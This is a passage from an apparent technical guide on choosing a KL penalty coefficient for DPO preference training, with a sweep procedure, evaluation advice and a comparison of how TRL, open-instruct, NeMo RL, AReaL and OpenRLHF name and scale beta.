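1. Run a baseline with $\lambda=0$. Log the penalty anyway, without adding it to the loss, and save checkpoints throughout. Keep $\beta$, the learning rate and the data fixed from here on, because $\beta$ changes the size of the updates as well as the preference scale, as Kruzhilov showed.
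2. Sweep $\lambda$ by factors of ten. The baseline suggests where to start. Suppose its DPO loss fell by 0.34 and its unweighted penalty reached 0.05 nats per token. With $\lambda=0.7$ the penalty would be 0.035, about a tenth of the fall, so 0.07, 0.7 and 7 are reasonable first values. If the code sums over 200-token responses instead of averaging, the middle value becomes 0.0035.
3. Compare the runs at equal steps and again at equal KL, using the saved checkpoints.
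4. Break the results down by response length.
5. Repeat the baseline and the most promising values with different random seeds, then test the final choice on prompts that played no part in choosing it.

Both comparisons in step 3 are necessary. Suppose the baseline ends at 40 nats with a win rate of 55%, and a penalised run ends at 20 nats with 58%. The penalised run is better at equal steps, but if the baseline also scored 58% when it passed 20 nats, stopping it there would have done as well without the extra computation. If the baseline scored only 54% there, the penalty has led to a better policy at the same KL. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* similarly argues for checking whether a method's gains come merely from a larger KL. Song and colleagues' summarisation results compare HyPO and DPO after one pass each, so they don't show whether an earlier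 DPO checkpoint would have matched HyPO.

Step 4 involves grouping the preference pairs by the length of the chosen response and checking the margin in each group. If the margin grows on short pairs but stays near zero on long ones, a penalty summed over tokens may be outweighing the preference signal, and averaging it over tokens is worth trying. For generated responses, it is better to group the prompts by the length of the starting model's answers. Grouping by the trained policy's own lengths would put different prompts in each group for each run, making win rates hard to compare.

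Using multiple seeds matters because the differences are often small. HyPO's 4.3-point gain over DPO on Song and colleagues' 1.4B model has a standard error of about 2 points, so an effect of this size is only just detectable with three seeds. Evaluating on 500 prompts also introduces a standard error of 2.2 points when the win rate is near 50%, even without any variation in training.

If several values of $\lambda$ are tied on quality, the one with the lowest KL on other prompts is the natural choice.

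### What current libraries log and expose

None of the five libraries below documents a separate KL coefficient for DPO. A developer who wants one has to change the loss code, as Maiya and colleagues did in their modified copy of OpenRLHF.

TRL logs the loss, the log-probabilities and implicit rewards of both responses, the margin, and the share of pairs with a positive margin. It also logs the entropy of the policy's next-token predictions, but on dataset text. The documented metrics don't include KL on the policy's own samples, the length of generated responses or the rate of unfinished ones. Evaluation on held-out pairs is off by default. Ai2's open-instruct logs a similar set, plus the average of the chosen and rejected rewards, which is a quick check for displacement. In the invented table, this average would be −0.2 for the healthy run and −3.5 for the displaced one, if the code sums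 log-ratios and multiplies by $\beta$.

NVIDIA's NeMo RL has the most misleading name for DPO's $\beta$, `reference_policy_kl_penalty`. *Direct Preference Optimization in NeMo RL* says this setting controls the strength of the KL penalty term, but the DPO loss in *nemo_rl.algorithms.loss.loss_functions* contains only a preference term and an optional supervised term. In the same module's reinforcement-learning loss, a setting with the same name does multiply a KL divergence. NVIDIA's *rl/nemo_rl/dpo*, a guide to a ready-made training step, states that the value corresponds to $\beta$ and gives a default of 0.05.

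NeMo RL's `reference_policy_kl_penalty` sets $\beta$, so its name can cause the procedure above to fail at the first step. Setting it to zero for a baseline "without the penalty" makes every margin zero. The preference loss then stays at 0.693 with no gradient, so the policy learns nothing from the pairs. Sweeping the setting by factors of ten changes $\beta$, not $\lambda$. AReaL's *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* (2026) also labels its `beta` setting "KL penalty". TRL's `f_divergence_type` selects among Wang and colleagues' variants of the DPO loss and doesn't add a separate penalty.

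OpenRLHF's *Supervised & Preference Training (SFT / RM / DPO)* calls $\beta$ a temperature, suggests values from 0.1 to 0.5, and lists a separate coefficient, `nll_loss_coef`, for a likelihood term on the chosen responses. TRL can combine DPO with a supervised loss through its list of loss types, and NeMo RL can do so through `sft_loss_weight`.

Libraries also differ in whether they sum or average log-probabilities. TRL's default loss sums them, and its `sigmoid_norm` option averages them over tokens. Open-instruct averages by default, with its `dpo_norm` loss, so a $\beta$ of 0.1 copied from TRL would give a far weaker push on each token. NeMo RL's `preference_average_log_probs` option was off by default in an earlier release, according to NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.loss_functions*. AReaL averages when it uses the IPO loss and, according to its documentation, so does TRL. At $\beta=0.1$,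 IPO's target gap of 5 nats then applies to the per-token average rather than to the whole response. Restoring the original target for two 200-token responses would require a $\beta$ of 20.

The scale of the logged rewards depends on the library. TRL multiplies them by $\beta$, but the code in NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.algorithms.loss_functions* (2025) logs the log-ratios without $\beta$. The displaced run's chosen reward would appear as −2.5 in TRL and −25 in that version of NeMo RL, or −0.125 in NeMo RL with per-token averaging on and 200-token responses.
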